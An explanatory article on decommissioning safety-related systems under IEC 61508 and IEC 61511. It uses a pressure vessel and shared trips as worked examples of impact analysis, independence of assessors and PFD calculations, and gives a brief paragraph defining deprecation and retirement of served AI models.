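# Decommissioning under IEC 61508, and what aircraft and nuclear retirement imply for withdrawing AI models

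## What decommissioning means in functional safety

In functional safety, decommissioning means taking equipment, or the system that protects people from it, out of service in a controlled way, including shutting it down and dismantling it. Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on a device responding correctly to what it senses. The *IEC61508 Guide* gives the example of a thermal sensor in the windings of an electric motor that cuts the power before the windings overheat. A dike around a storage tank also protects people, but engineers class it as a passive measure because it works without sensing or responding to anything.

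IEC 61508, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the general standard for functional safety. It applies to safety systems with electrical, electronic or programmable electronic (E/E/PE) parts. Some industries have their own standards based on it, such as IEC 61511 for refineries and other process plants. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) traces the standard to a debate in the 1980s over whether programmable controllers were fit to run safety logic, which until then had run on electromechanical relays. Many engineers doubted that they were, because software faults could stay hidden for years, and software was easy to change and each change might introduce a new fault.

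The first edition of IEC 61508 came out in 1998. The current edition is IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). Voting on a third edition with the same title, IEC (2026), closed on 13 November 2026, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The third edition seems likely to keep decommissioning as the last phase of a system's life, as the draft that IEC (2025) sent to national committees does.

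### A vessel, a sensor and a valve

In a chemical plant, for example, a pipe feeds a steel vessel, and an ordinary controller adjusts the feed to keep the pressure steady. Occasionally that controller fails and the pressure rises. A separate pressure sensor, a second controller and a valve on the feed pipe protect against this. When the sensor reads a pressure above a set limit, the second controller closes the valve to stop the feed.

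The vessel is the equipment under control (EUC), meaning the machine, plant or process whose hazards the protection guards against. The sensor, the second controller and the valve together form a safety-related system, which IEC 61511 calls a safety instrumented system. Closing the feed when the pressure passes the limit is a safety function, a defined action that brings the equipment to a safe state or keeps it there when a particular hazard arises. One system can carry out several safety functions. For example, the same controller might also close the valve when the liquid level gets too high.

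The EUC does not include its own protection. Lundteigen explains that analysts first assess how dangerous the vessel would be without any protection, then add safety functions. The ordinary controller, called the EUC control system, is also separate from the EUC. The final draft of the first edition, IEC (1997), does not let an owner claim a rate lower than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about one in eleven years, for this controller. An owner who wants to claim a lower rate has to treat the controller as a safety-related system and meet the standard's requirements for it.

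### How reliable a safety function has to be

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the average chance that a safety function fails when something calls on it. Suppose the ordinary controller lets the pressure run away once every two years, and the PFD of the shut-off is 0.005. Suppose also that nothing else stands between high pressure and a burst. Then

burst frequency = demand rate × PFD = 0.5 per year × 0.005 = 0.0025 per year,

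or one burst in 400 years. The reciprocal of the PFD, here 200, is the risk reduction factor: bursts are 200 times rarer than they would be without the shut-off.

IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the most demanding. These are the bands for low-demand functions, those that something calls on less than once a year on average:

| SIL | PFD | Risk reduction factor |
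|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | above 10, up to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | above 100, up to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | above 1,000, up to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | above 10,000, up to 100,000 |

The vessel's shut-off, at 0.005, falls in the SIL 2 band. The standard does not cover a system that can meet the whole need alone with less than SIL 1 reliability. IEC also accepts no claimed failure probability below 0.00001 for a single system, because it considers that relatively complex systems cannot currently do better. Some industries regard even SIL 4 as unrealistic and exclude it, according to Lundteigen, while railway signalling relies on it heavily. For functions that act more often or continuously, the measure is dangerous failures per hour instead.

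A SIL also determines how much care must go into the hardware design, software, procedures and tools, because a PFD does not capture every kind of failure. A calculation based on how often valves stick will not account for a programming mistake that has been in the controller since installation.

A safety integrity level applies to a function, not to the equipment that performs it. If one controller runs the SIL 2 pressure shut-off and a SIL 1 level shut-off, the parts they share have to meet SIL 2, unless the designers can show that the two functions are sufficiently independent. Removing "the level system" later may therefore also remove parts that the pressure shut-off needs.

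### The sixteen phases

IEC 61508 organizes its requirements by the sixteen phases of a lifecycle. The phase names below come from the 2010 edition, slightly shortened; phases 9 to 11 have different labels in older documents.

| Phase | Name | For the vessel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Concept | Engineers learn what the vessel does and what stands near it |
| 2 | Overall scope definition | They draw the boundary of the vessel and its ordinary control |
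| 3 | Hazard and risk analysis | They find that high pressure could burst it, and estimate how often |
| 4 | Overall safety requirements | They state that the feed must stop, and how reliably |
| 5 | Safety requirements allocation | They assign that function to an electronic system, at SIL 2 |
| 6 | Operation and maintenance planning | They plan routine tests of the sensor and valve |
| 7 | Safety validation planning | They plan how to prove that the protection works |
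| 8 | Installation and commissioning planning | They plan how to fit it and start it up |
| 9 | E/E/PE system safety requirements specification | They write the detailed specification |
| 10 | E/E/PE safety-related systems: realisation | A supplier designs and builds the system |
| 11 | Other risk reduction measures | Other engineers provide what is not electronic, such as a blast wall |
| 12 | Installation and commissioning | Fitters install the system and bring it into use |
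| 13 | Safety validation | The owner confirms on site that it meets the phase 4 requirements |
| 14 | Operation, maintenance and repair | Staff run, test and mend it |
| 15 | Modification and retrofit | The owner changes something |
| 16 | Decommissioning or disposal | The owner takes the vessel out of service |

The plant's owner is responsible for all sixteen phases, though Lundteigen notes that owners often contract out the first twelve. Operation and modification then last ten to thirty years, sometimes longer. By the end, the people who did the original analysis have probably left. The 1997 draft addresses this, at least on paper, by requiring the owner to maintain the hazard and risk analysis from phase 3 through to phase 16, so that whoever takes the vessel out of service can look up why each protection is there.

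In the standard's diagram, an arrow runs from phase 15 back to whichever earlier phase the change reopens. A new pressure limit, for example, may send the engineers back to phase 4 and then through every later phase again. The standard's text also requires a return to an earlier phase when decommissioning work in phase 16 affects any safety-related system, although the diagram shows no arrow for this.

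### Modification, partial removal, full removal and disposal

People use "taking it out" for several different jobs, and the safety question changes from one to the next.

A modification changes a system that stays in service. For example, the owner might replace the pressure sensor with a newer type or lower the limit at which the valve closes. The hazard and the safety function remain, and the function needs to be checked to make sure it is still as reliable as required.

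In a partial removal some of the protection goes and the rest stays. The owner might drop the level shut-off and keep the pressure shut-off, which at least is easy to see. It is harder to notice when the owner removes a spare. Suppose the feed pipe had two valves in a row, either of which could stop the flow, each with a 0.02 chance of sticking. If they fail independently, both stick in 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 of demands, a figure in the SIL 3 band. With one valve gone the figure is 0.02, in the SIL 1 band. The function still has its name and still passes its test, and it has become fifty times less reliable. (Real pairs do worse than 0.0004, since the same dirt can jam both valves, but the direction is the same.)

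Full removal takes out the whole safety-related system, and its effect on safety depends on whether the equipment is retired too. If the owner permanently empties the vessel and disconnects it from its feed, the feed can no longer cause a burst. If the vessel stays in use, something else has to provide the protection, or the owner has to show that the hazard no longer exists. IEC describes the aim of phase 16 of IEC 61508 in terms of decommissioning or disposing of the EUC, which here is the vessel. On that wording, removing the shut-off from a vessel that stays in use belongs to phase 15, as a modification of the plant's protection, even though the technicians would call it decommissioning.

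Disposal deals with the physical material, such as scrapping the steel, selling the controller, and getting rid of any residue in the vessel. IEC 61508 puts it in the same phase as decommissioning, but the two can happen years apart. For example, a valve kept in a storeroom no longer protects anyone, but it has not been disposed of. The standard also does not cover much of the danger in disposal, because it excludes hazards from the electronic equipment itself, such as electric shock.

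### Why removal is a safety matter

A safety standard has reason to cover the end of a system's life, even though a stopped machine seems harmless, because a protective function may guard something that stays in service.

If the owner removes the shut-off while the vessel is still in use, the expected frequency of bursts rises from once in 400 years to once every two years, which is how often the ordinary controller fails. Even with a better ordinary controller, the limit in the 1997 draft would let the owner claim no better than about one dangerous failure in eleven years. Bursts would then be 35 times as frequent as they were with the shut-off in place.

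If a plant wrongly removes a low-demand safety function, such as a shut-off, the mistake may go unnoticed at first because the function is idle nearly all the time. If demands arrive at random and average one every two years, the chance of having none in the first year is about 61%. Someone may then take the uneventful year as evidence that the shut-off was unnecessary.

Decommissioning one vessel can also affect neighbouring equipment that stays in service. A second vessel might share the controller, its power supply or the feed valve, and lose protection when a crew dismantles the first. IEC 61508 therefore requires the study before any decommissioning to cover adjacent equipment and the systems that protect it. Removing ordinary equipment can also increase risk. If the old vessel's cooling loop also kept its neighbour's temperature down, removing the loop leaves the neighbour's safety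 functions intact, but they will be needed more often. By the formula above, doubling the demand rate doubles the frequency of accidents.

During shutdown, crews drain the vessel, flush it and perhaps blow it through with gas from a hose. The shut-off is the only function designed to protect against high pressure, and it works by closing the feed valve, so it cannot stop gas coming from the hose. The crew may therefore need protection for a few days that the plant never needed in thirty years of operation. According to a note in the 1997 draft, the functional safety requirements during decommissioning may differ from those during operation.

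### The vocabulary for AI models

Companies that run AI models for customers also withdraw them, and they have their own terms for it. A served model runs on its provider's or a cloud company's computers, and customers reach it over a network. Its weights are the stored numbers that make up the trained model. Deprecation is the announcement of a retirement date for a served model that still works, and retirement is the point at which requests to it fail. A dependent is a person, product or safety function that relies on the model. Retirement ends the service, but the provider may keep the weights and so be able to run the model again, much as a plant may keep the old valve in its storeroom.

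## What IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 require before removal

Both standards require the owner to study how a removal will affect safety, and to get authorisation, before removal begins. The requirements are in clause 7.17 of IEC 61508 Part 1, "Decommissioning or disposal", and clause 18 of IEC 61511 Part 1, which covers decommissioning a safety instrumented system. Neither clause is much longer than a page. In both standards, "shall" marks a requirement, while notes and informative annexes only give guidance.

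The requirements of clause 7.17 below come from IEC's 1997 draft. The clause has the same number and title in the published first edition, IEC (1998), and in GB/T 20438.1-2017, a Chinese national standard that follows the 2010 edition. Some of the wording may have changed since the draft, so a company working to the 2010 edition, IEC (2010), should check its own copy before relying on a particular phrase.

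The 1997 draft and the later Chinese text both exclude precautions against people who damage a safety system without authorisation. But the Chinese text also requires analysts to consider malicious and unauthorised actions in the hazard and risk analysis, for every relevant phase of the lifecycle. This change affects removal because clause 7.17 calls for such an analysis, so analysts would now have to consider, for example, someone tampering with a controller while its cabinet is open.

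### The steps of clause 7.17

Suppose the owner wants to scrap the pressure vessel described earlier. Its safety controller also runs the level shut-off on the vessel beside it, which will stay in use.

Under IEC's draft, the decommissioning phase can begin only when someone issues an authorised request, following the company's own procedures for managing functional safety. A request for a modification has to describe the change, the reasons for it and the hazards it may affect. Clause 7.17 doesn't specify what a removal request must contain, though a sensible owner would cover the same points.

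The next step is the impact analysis, the study of how the removal affects every safety function that depends on the thing removed. It must cover any safety-related system associated with the vessel, as well as adjacent equipment and its protection systems. It must include a hazard and risk analysis detailed enough to show how much of the lifecycle the owner will have to repeat. In the example, the analysts should discover at this point that the controller also serves the second vessel. The owner then has to document the results.

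The equivalent clause for modifications requires analysts to consider other changes going on at the same time, but it does not mention adjacent equipment. An owner who is scrapping one vessel while rewiring another would benefit from considering both factors.

Clause 7.17 sets out the steps in a slightly awkward order. It puts the impact analysis first, then allows the decommissioning phase to start only on an authorised request, then makes authorisation depend on the results of the analysis. In practice, someone probably raises a request, analysts study it, and a manager signs or refuses it, which is the sequence in IEC's example diagram for modifications. The draft does not name the manager. It requires each company to consider who has authority to approve modifications, and the same person would presumably approve removals.

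Before the work begins, the owner must also prepare a plan with procedures for closing down and dismantling the safety-related systems. Clause 7.17 does not require the plan to cover work on the vessel itself, such as draining it, but the two jobs affect each other. If the crew closes down the pressure shut-off on Monday and disconnects the feed on Thursday, the vessel has no automatic protection against high pressure for three days. The clause's objective is appropriate functional safety both during and after the work, so the crew should normally close down the shut-off last.

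If any part of the work affects the functional safety of a safety-related system, the owner must return to the appropriate earlier phase and repeat every phase after it. In the example, removing the pressure shut-off changes the program in the shared controller. The engineers would probably go back to the phase where they write the detailed specification. They would then revise the program, install it, and confirm on site that the second vessel's level shut-off still works.

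IEC adds in a note that a new hazard analysis may change the SIL of the systems that remain. For example, if losing the scrapped vessel's cooling loop doubled the demands on one of its neighbour's safety functions, that function's PFD would have to halve. A required PFD of 0.015 would become 0.0075, moving the function from SIL 1 to SIL 2.

Because functional safety has to be appropriate throughout, the owner needs either to finish this rework before the removal or to protect the second vessel in some other way in the meantime. Clause 7.17 does not state that the rework has to come first. Testing may also be harder than when the system was new, because the second vessel is running. For modifications, IEC warns owners not to assume that the original test procedures are still valid or practicable on equipment in operation, and the same problem arises here.

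Finally, the owner has to keep a chronological record of the work, with references to the plan and the impact analysis.

An informative annex to the draft gives names to the documents that the phase produces:

| Document | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Report | The results of the impact analysis |
| Plan | The procedures for closing down and dismantling |
| Log | The dated record of what people did |

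The annex's document names are only examples, and the owner of a small system can put everything in one binder. For modifications, the annex lists a request, a report and a log. It lists no request for decommissioning, although that phase cannot start without one.

The draft also lets owners skip some requirements for a simple system if they have dependable field experience that gives confidence in the system's reliability and they justify each exemption. For example, a plant with a single relay that cuts power to a pump might not need all of the steps above.

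### Who checks the removal

IEC's draft also requires a functional safety assessment, because the people who plan a removal may overlook something. This is an investigation of whether the safety-related systems achieve the required safety. The assessment covers every phase, including decommissioning. The assessors must have access to everyone involved and to all relevant information and equipment, and they recommend acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection.

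The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019) distinguishes an assessment from two other checks. Verification confirms that the output of a particular phase meets the requirements for that phase. An audit examines whether procedures are suitable and whether people follow them. An assessment draws on both and also considers whether the requirements themselves were good enough. For example, if whoever wrote the dismantling procedure did not know about the shared controller, a crew might follow the procedure perfectly and still leave the second vessel unprotected. An assessment should catch this mistake even if an audit misses it.

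How independent the assessors should be depends on what would happen if the safety-related system failed when needed. The 1997 draft gives these minimum levels for decommissioning:

| Typical consequence of failure | Familiar, simpler or standardised design | Unfamiliar, complex or novel design |
|---|---|---|
| A: minor injury | Independent person | Independent person |
| B: serious permanent injury, or one death | Independent person | Independent department |
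| C: several deaths | Independent department | Independent organisation |
| D: very many deaths | Independent organisation | Independent organisation |

The levels are strong recommendations, and an owner who chooses a lower one should write down why. If no industry standard specifies which column applies, the owner should also explain the choice of column. An independent organisation can be part of the same company if its management and resources are separate from those of the people responsible for the main development.

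If a burst would probably kill one operator, the vessel falls in row B, and one independent person could assess the removal if the design is familiar. If the second vessel stands beside a busy control room, a failure of its own protection could kill several people, so assessing the shared controller would need at least an independent department.

For the design and building of a safety-related system, the draft instead sets independence by SIL, which can give a different answer for the same function. A SIL reflects how often demands occur as well as how much harm could follow, so a function that guards against several deaths may need only SIL 1 if demands are very rare. An independent person is then enough to assess the design, but the removal requires at least an independent department. That seems reasonable, since the removal takes away the protection without reducing the possible harm.

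Under the draft, assessors may do an assessment after each phase or after several phases, as long as they have done one before the hazards are present. For a removal, this presumably means before the crew does anything that creates a new hazard, such as connecting a gas hose to the vessel.

### Clause 18 of IEC 61511

The clause 18 requirements described here come from the 2003 edition of IEC 61511, *Safety instrumented systems for the process industry sector* (2003). The current edition was published in 2016 and amended in 2017, and a set of IEC 61511 documents issued in February 2026 still includes it. Clause references in the 61508 Association's guidance show that decommissioning is still in clause 18 of the 2016 edition, though the wording may differ, as with IEC 61508.

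Clause 18 has two objectives. The owner must carry out a proper review and obtain authorisation before decommissioning any safety instrumented system from active service, and the required safety functions must remain operational during the work.

The steps in IEC 61511 resemble those in IEC 61508, with a few differences. The owner first needs procedures for authorising and controlling changes. These must include a clear way to identify and request the work and to identify the hazards it may affect. Clause 7.17 of IEC 61508, by contrast, does not require the request to mention hazards.

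The owner then analyses how the proposed work would affect functional safety. This includes updating the hazard and risk assessment, which takes much less work if the owner has kept it current since start-up. The analysis has to consider safety during the work and the effect on adjacent operating units and facility services, which presumably include compressed air, cooling water and electricity. IEC 61508 mentions only adjacent equipment and its protection, so an analyst who followed it narrowly might check the second vessel but miss the compressor that supplies air to valves across the site.

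The owner uses the results in safety planning to decide which earlier requirements, including verification and validation, apply again. Nobody may start the work without proper authorisation.

Keeping the required functions operational is the most demanding part of clause 18, and it is easy to underestimate. A shut-off on the feed pipe, for example, is required until the vessel is empty and permanently disconnected from its feed. Only then can the crew remove it. The same rule applies when the owner replaces an old safety controller on a vessel that is still in use. If the crew disconnects the old controller on Friday and connects the new one on Monday, they need to stop the vessel for the weekend or provide some other protection that is good enough for those three days. Otherwise, they need to run the two controllers in parallel.

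Clause 18 does not require a separate plan for closing down and dismantling, or a chronological log. For modifications, though, IEC's 2003 edition requires quite a full set of records in clause 17:

- a description of the change and the reason for it
- the hazards that it may affect, and the analysis of its impact
- all approvals
- tests showing that the changed parts work and that the unchanged parts still do
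- the history of the system's configuration

An owner who handles a removal like any other change, and keeps the same records, will do roughly what IEC 61508 requires.

The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 does not specify who must meet its requirements. Safety planning and national regulations assign that responsibility to parties such as owners, contractors and suppliers, and local process safety law takes precedence over the standard. The 61508 Association holds the plant's owner or end user responsible for assessments.

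### The assessment before decommissioning

IEC 61511 provides for an assessment before decommissioning. The 61508 Association lists five stages of assessment from the 2016 edition. The first three take place before start-up, the fourth after the plant has gained some operating and maintenance experience, and the fifth after modification and before decommissioning.

The five stages come from a note, however, so the timing is a suggestion. The assessment itself is mandatory, and its only fixed deadline is before hazards are introduced. Taking out a safety system while the vessel stays in use would expose people nearby to a danger that the system had been controlling. It would therefore be a poor argument for an owner to say that the removal introduces no hazard because the vessel was there all along.

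According to the Association, a stage 5 assessment has to start before work begins on site. The assessor confirms that the plans cover hazards and failures that may occur during the work. The assessment can finish only after the crew has completed the work and the owner has revalidated the changed parts. A single assessment may be enough for a small job, but the Association suggests considering splitting it into three parts for any job that is large, complex or longer than several months. If the plant keeps running throughout the work, full validation may not be feasible, and the assessor has to judge whether the testing was enough for the risks.

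The Association wrote this advice mainly for modifications and mentions decommissioning in brackets, so an assessor has to adapt it. When a whole safety system is removed, the final check has to focus on the systems around it, because nothing is left of the removed system to validate. The check could test, for instance, whether the second vessel's shut-off still closes its valve and whether the control room still gets the alarm.

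IEC 61511 requires the assessment team to include at least one senior, competent person who was not involved in the project design team. The assessment plan must also consider the team's skills, authority and any further independence it needs. The Association recommends assessors who know the subject well enough to notice what is missing, because in its view the most serious failings tend to be in areas that nobody addressed. This matters for removals because checking that each known dependent was analysed will not reveal a dependent that nobody wrote down.

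### Removing the equipment or removing its protection

The main difference between the two standards is in what the owner removes. Clause 7.17 of IEC 61508 is about decommissioning or disposing of the equipment under control. Clause 18 of IEC 61511 is about taking a safety instrumented system out of active service, whether or not the process that it protects continues. (IEC 61511 uses "process" where IEC 61508 uses "equipment under control".)

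The difference decides which clause an owner would turn to first:

| What the owner does | IEC 61508 | IEC 61511 |
|---|---|---|
| Scraps the vessel and its whole safety system | 7.17, decommissioning | 18, decommissioning |
| Keeps the vessel in use and removes its whole safety system | 7.16, modification | 18, decommissioning |
| Scraps the vessel but keeps the shared controller for its neighbour | 7.17, then back to an earlier phase | 17, modification |
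| Keeps the vessel in use and removes a cooling loop | 7.16, modification | 17, review of how demands change |

The second row is the dangerous case because the owner removes the protection while the hazard remains. IEC 61511 treats this as decommissioning, so the owner must keep required functions working, which means replacing the shut-off if the vessel still needs it. IEC 61508 leads to much the same result through its modification clause, but only if someone recognises the job as a modification.

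Clause 7.17 is not entirely consistent about what the owner removes. Its objective concerns the equipment, but the plan it requires covers only the closing down and dismantling of the safety-related systems. IEC's drafters probably assumed the two would be removed together, as they often are.

In the last row, the owner does not change any safety system. Clause 17 of IEC 61511 covers such cases only in a note, as guidance. The note recommends reviewing changes to ordinary controls, other equipment and operating conditions to see whether they alter the kind or frequency of demands on the safety system. If the changes make those demands worse, the owner should consider whether the existing protection is still sufficient.

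### Road vehicles and railways

The functional safety standard for road vehicles is ISO 26262, and its Part 7 covers the period after development. China's national version of Part 7 was titled "Production and operation" in 2017, while the later version, *Road vehicles* (2022), is titled "Production, operation, service and decommissioning". Unlike the owner of a chemical plant, a car maker cannot authorise the decommissioning work or keep a log of it, because it sells the car and a stranger scraps it fifteen or twenty years later. But it can provide instructions, for example on how to make the airbags safe before dismantling.

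The 2017 edition of the railway standard EN 50126-1 has a lifecycle of twelve phases, ending with decommissioning. It covers reliability, availability and maintainability as well as safety, so a railway removing an old signalling system has reason to study the effect on both train service and accidents. IEC 61508, by contrast, is concerned mainly with harm to people and the environment.

### The third edition of IEC 61508

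The third edition was not yet out in early December 2026, when IEC still had it in development.

Clause 7.17 will probably change little. In the draft that IEC sent out for voting in 2025, it keeps its number, title and division into an objective and requirements. None of the five significant changes that IEC lists is about decommissioning. They concern the treatment of AI software, human factors and security; the links between the parts of the standard; the difference between the SIL a function requires and the capability a system achieves; staff competence; and independence.

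The change to the independence requirements may still affect removals. The independence tables in the 1997 draft cover only functional safety assessment, and industry standards may specify how independent the people doing verification must be. The 2025 draft moves independence to a new binding annex, with separate tables for verification, for validation, and for audit and assessment. An owner scrapping a vessel may therefore need an independent person earlier, to check the impact analysis itself. The more detailed competence requirements could also affect removals, since decommissioning often happens after experienced staff have left.

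### What the clauses leave open

Neither clause sets a notice period, so the crew can start as soon as the owner has finished the analysis, prepared any plan the standard requires and obtained authorisation. The standards set the order of these steps, but the owner decides how much time to leave between them.

Neither clause gives the owner a duty to outside users, such as warning them that a service will stop or helping them find another supply. IEC 61508 extends the analysis to adjacent equipment, and IEC 61511 extends it to adjacent operating units and facility services. Suppose a factory across the road buys steam from the plant to keep one of its own tanks at a safe temperature. A careful analyst would include the factory, but neither clause clearly requires it.

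The closest provisions to a duty to inform are in other clauses. In the 2003 edition of IEC 61511, the clause on modifications recommends notifying and training affected personnel, which probably means people who work at the plant. Clause 18 does not repeat this. The general management requirements in the 1997 draft of IEC 61508 include considering training and information for the emergency services where appropriate. The gap probably exists because both standards were written for an owner who controls the hazard and its protection on a single site, where the owner's procedures can reach everyone who depends on the protection.

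The owner also has no numerical test for when the job is finished. The 1997 draft requires phase 16 to achieve the required functional safety during and after the work. For the second vessel, this includes a numerical target because its shut-off has a SIL to meet. For the scrapped vessel, there is no limit on the residue left inside, no minimum monitoring period and no final certificate. Clause 7.17 requires the owner to maintain the log but does not specify for how long.

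## How to analyse the effects of removal

IEC 61511 requires an impact analysis before a removal but gives no method for one. The guidance published alongside it, *IS/IEC 61511-2* (2003), has "No further guidance provided" under every paragraph of the clauses on modification and decommissioning. IEC (2016) has since replaced that guidance with an edition containing examples from all phases of the lifecycle.

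Analysts can put a method together from requirements elsewhere in the standard, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 61511-1* (2003) reproduces unchanged. Emerson's *SIS 303* (2005), a short training course from a company that makes safety controllers, adds practical advice. The method has six steps:

1. List the safety functions.
2. Trace the sensors, logic and valves that they share.
3. Find the neighbours that rely on those parts.
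4. Assess the period of the work.
5. Assess the end state.
6. Decide what to validate again.

Suppose units A and B draw the same reactant from one feed line, and the owner is closing A. A's safety system has a pressure sensor and a valve on the shared line, and a logic solver, the device that controls when the valve closes. This automatic shut-off, called a trip, also protects B because the valve stops the feed to both units. B also has a relief valve, which opens by itself to let gas out when the pressure gets too high.

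### List the functions

The list should be organised by function, because you cannot tell from a cabinet of electronics how many hazards it guards against. The best starting point is the safety requirements specification, which the designers worked from. IEC 61511 requires it to include, for each function, the safe condition, the reading at which the function acts, the SIL, and the assumed sources and rate of demands. The demand rates are especially useful because shutting down equipment often changes them.

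The analysts also need to consider every operating mode, including start-up, shutdown and maintenance, because a function that keeps a heater off until fans have cleared it of gas may matter for only ten minutes a year. Their list should also include any alarm that the plant relies on an operator to respond to when the safety system detects a dangerous fault in itself, since IEC 61511 counts that alarm as part of the safety system.

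The effects of removal are harder to analyse in old plants. The 61508 Association's *Guidance for the Management of Legacy Safety Systems* (2011), which covers systems installed before IEC 61508 came out, describes a general lack of awareness of exactly what role safety systems play, particularly those that have been in place for many years. It also warns that design records vary. These older systems are the ones that owners are most likely to be removing. If the documents are out of date, Emerson advises stopping the planning until an audit has brought them into line with what is installed. The audit may take weeks, but if a function is missing from the list, nobody will trace, calculate or test it.

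### Trace the shared parts

For each function, the analysts follow the signal from the sensor through the logic to the valve and write down every device on the way, including power supplies and compressed air. They then read the result in the other direction, from each device to all the functions that use it. For A and B, the main devices look like this:

| Device | A's high-level trip | A's high-pressure trip | B's high-pressure protection |
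|---|---|---|---|
| Level sensor in A | Yes | No | No |
| Pressure sensor on the feed line | No | Yes | Yes |
| Logic solver | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Feed valve | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the level sensor can be removed when A closes. B still depends on the other three devices, even if every drawing labels them as A's equipment.

Ordinary control needs the same check. IEC 61511 lets a safety system share a sensor or valve with the ordinary controller under certain conditions. If B's ordinary controller also reads the pressure sensor on the feed line, removing that sensor might cause the controller to let the pressure rise out of control, and would leave the trip that should then act without a reading.

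Replacing one shared part can also change the reliability of the whole function. A trip fails if its sensor, logic solver or valve fails, so their probabilities of failure on demand (PFDs) roughly add up. In a worked example for a reactor, *IS/IEC 61511-2* gives 0.0022 for the sensor, 0.0001 for the logic solver and 0.0018 for the valve, a total of 0.0041. Doubling the valve's PFD would therefore raise the total far more than doubling the logic solver's.

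### Find the neighbours

Analysts can find some affected neighbours by tracing shared devices, but a unit can also depend on A in ways that the safety system's drawings do not show. For example, B's operators may watch a gauge in A's control room. The units may also share a flare, which burns off gas that they release in an emergency. IEC 61511 requires designers to identify conditions that are safe one at a time but dangerous together, such as several units releasing gas to the same flare. If closing A also removes a second flare, the remaining units may overload the one that is left.

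Testing is another possible dependency. The valve in the reactor example achieves 0.0018 only because software confirms that it has closed each time it operates, typically once in every eight-hour batch. The calculation assumes a test at least once a week. It multiplies the rate of dangerous failures, 1 in 50,000 hours, by the average time that a failure lasts, which is half the test interval plus eight hours for repair:

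PFD of the valve = (168 ÷ 2 + 8) ÷ 50,000 = 0.0018.

Suppose the valve serves two units but only one runs in batches. When that unit closes, the frequent checks stop. With one test a year, the same formula gives (8,760 ÷ 2 + 8) ÷ 50,000 = 0.088. The trip drops from SIL 2 to the weak end of SIL 1, even though the trip itself has not changed. The design in the example avoids this because the logic solver holds the valve shut if a week passes without a successful test, but an older design may lack this feature.

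### Assess the period of the work

Suppose B has 0.2 demands a year, or one every five years. Its relief valve has a PFD of 0.01, the trip it shares with A has a PFD of 0.005, and the owner's target is at most one accident in 100,000 years. An accident needs a demand and the failure of both protections, so

accident frequency = 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.00001 per year,

which just meets the target. Without the trip, only the relief valve is left:

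accident frequency = 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 per year,

or one accident in 500 years, which is 200 times the target.

If the crew dismantles the trip when A closes and a replacement starts working six weeks later, the chance of an accident in between is 0.002 × 6/52 = 0.00023, or about 1 in 4,300. At the target rate, B would take about 23 years to accumulate that much risk. Without the trip, B accumulates a full year's permitted risk in about 44 hours.

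A 1 in 4,300 chance of an accident is still small, and there is a 98% chance that B will have no demands during the six weeks. But a company that did the same at fifty units every year would average more than one accident a century, compared with one every 2,000 years if all fifty units stayed on target.

IEC 61511 requires maintenance procedures to include the extra precautions that apply while a safety system is bypassed (switched out of action). Like an owner replacing an old safety controller, the owner of A and B can keep A's trip running until B has a working replacement, stop B for the six weeks, or protect B in some other way, such as programming B's ordinary controller to close a valve on B's own feed. The standard limits the risk reduction claimed for an ordinary controller to less than 10, so the six-week gap would still use up more than 2.3 years of the target. If that controller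 causes most of the demands, this measure may not help at all.

If a crew works only during the day on a unit that runs around the clock, Emerson recommends testing the safety system before the evening and night shifts rely on it. Technicians may also have manually held some controller values fixed to do their work. IEC 61511 requires them to remove those fixed values and return every bypass to its normal position after validation and before the hazards are present again.

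### Assess the end state

Once A has gone, B needs a trip with a PFD no higher than

0.00001 ÷ (0.2 × 0.01) = 0.005,

which is in the SIL 2 band. But an order for "a SIL 2 trip" might not be enough. A trip with a PFD of 0.009 is also SIL 2, and it would leave B at nearly twice the target. This can easily happen, because some users choose the longest test interval that the SIL allows in order to save on maintenance. As *IS/IEC 61511-2* points out, that can encourage designs near the weak end of the band. The owner should therefore specify the 0.005 as well as the SIL.

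Closing A may also make B safer. Suppose three quarters of B's demands came from pressure surges that A caused on the shared line. Without A, B has 0.05 demands a year, and the highest acceptable PFD is 0.00001 ÷ (0.05 × 0.01) = 0.02, so a SIL 1 trip can be enough.

| Case | Demands per year | PFD of trip | Accidents per year | Multiple of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before A closes | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.00001 | 1 |
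| No trip, demands unchanged | 0.2 | No trip | 0.002 | 200 |
| No trip, fewer demands | 0.05 | No trip | 0.0005 | 50 |
| SIL 2 replacement, demands unchanged | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.00001 | 1 |
| SIL 1 replacement, fewer demands | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00001 | 1 |

The owner needs good evidence for the lower demand rate. Records from after the closure will not help much, because even at the old rate B could easily go five years without a demand. The case has to rest on knowing what caused the earlier demands. If the remaining demands come from B's ordinary controller, the owner also cannot claim a failure rate below 0.088 a year for that controller. The highest acceptable PFD is then about 0.011, which is only just within SIL 1.

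The relief valve's PFD is also worth checking. A table from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) gives 0.01 for rough screening, on the assumption that the valve is well designed, inspected and maintained. The same table lists published values from 0.1 to 0.00001. If the PFD of B's relief valve is 0.1, B has been running at ten times its target all along, and a trip as good as the old one will not bring it down to the target.

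All these calculations assume that the relief valve and the trip fail independently of each other and of whatever causes the demand. IEC 61511 requires designers to assess this assumption and gives the example of deposits that might plug both relief valves and sensors. If deposits caused one in ten of the trip's failures and also blocked the relief valve each time, both protections would fail in at least 0.0005 of demands. At 0.2 demands a year, that means an average of at least one accident every 10,000 years, which is ten times the target rate.

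*IS/IEC 61511-2* uses a share of one in ten for pairs of identical sensors or valves. The share should be lower for a relief valve and an electronic trip, which have little in common, but even one in a hundred would roughly double B's accident rate.

A replacement can make this worse if the owner, to save money, buys the same model of controller for B's new trip as for its ordinary control. A fault in that model could then cause a demand on the trip and disable it at the same time.

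### Decide what to validate again

Emerson advises validating, from end to end, every remaining function that a partial removal could have affected, which for some systems means all of them. IEC 61511 also requires a full proof test, which looks for hidden faults, after any change to the logic solver's program, unless a review and partial tests show that the engineers made the change correctly.

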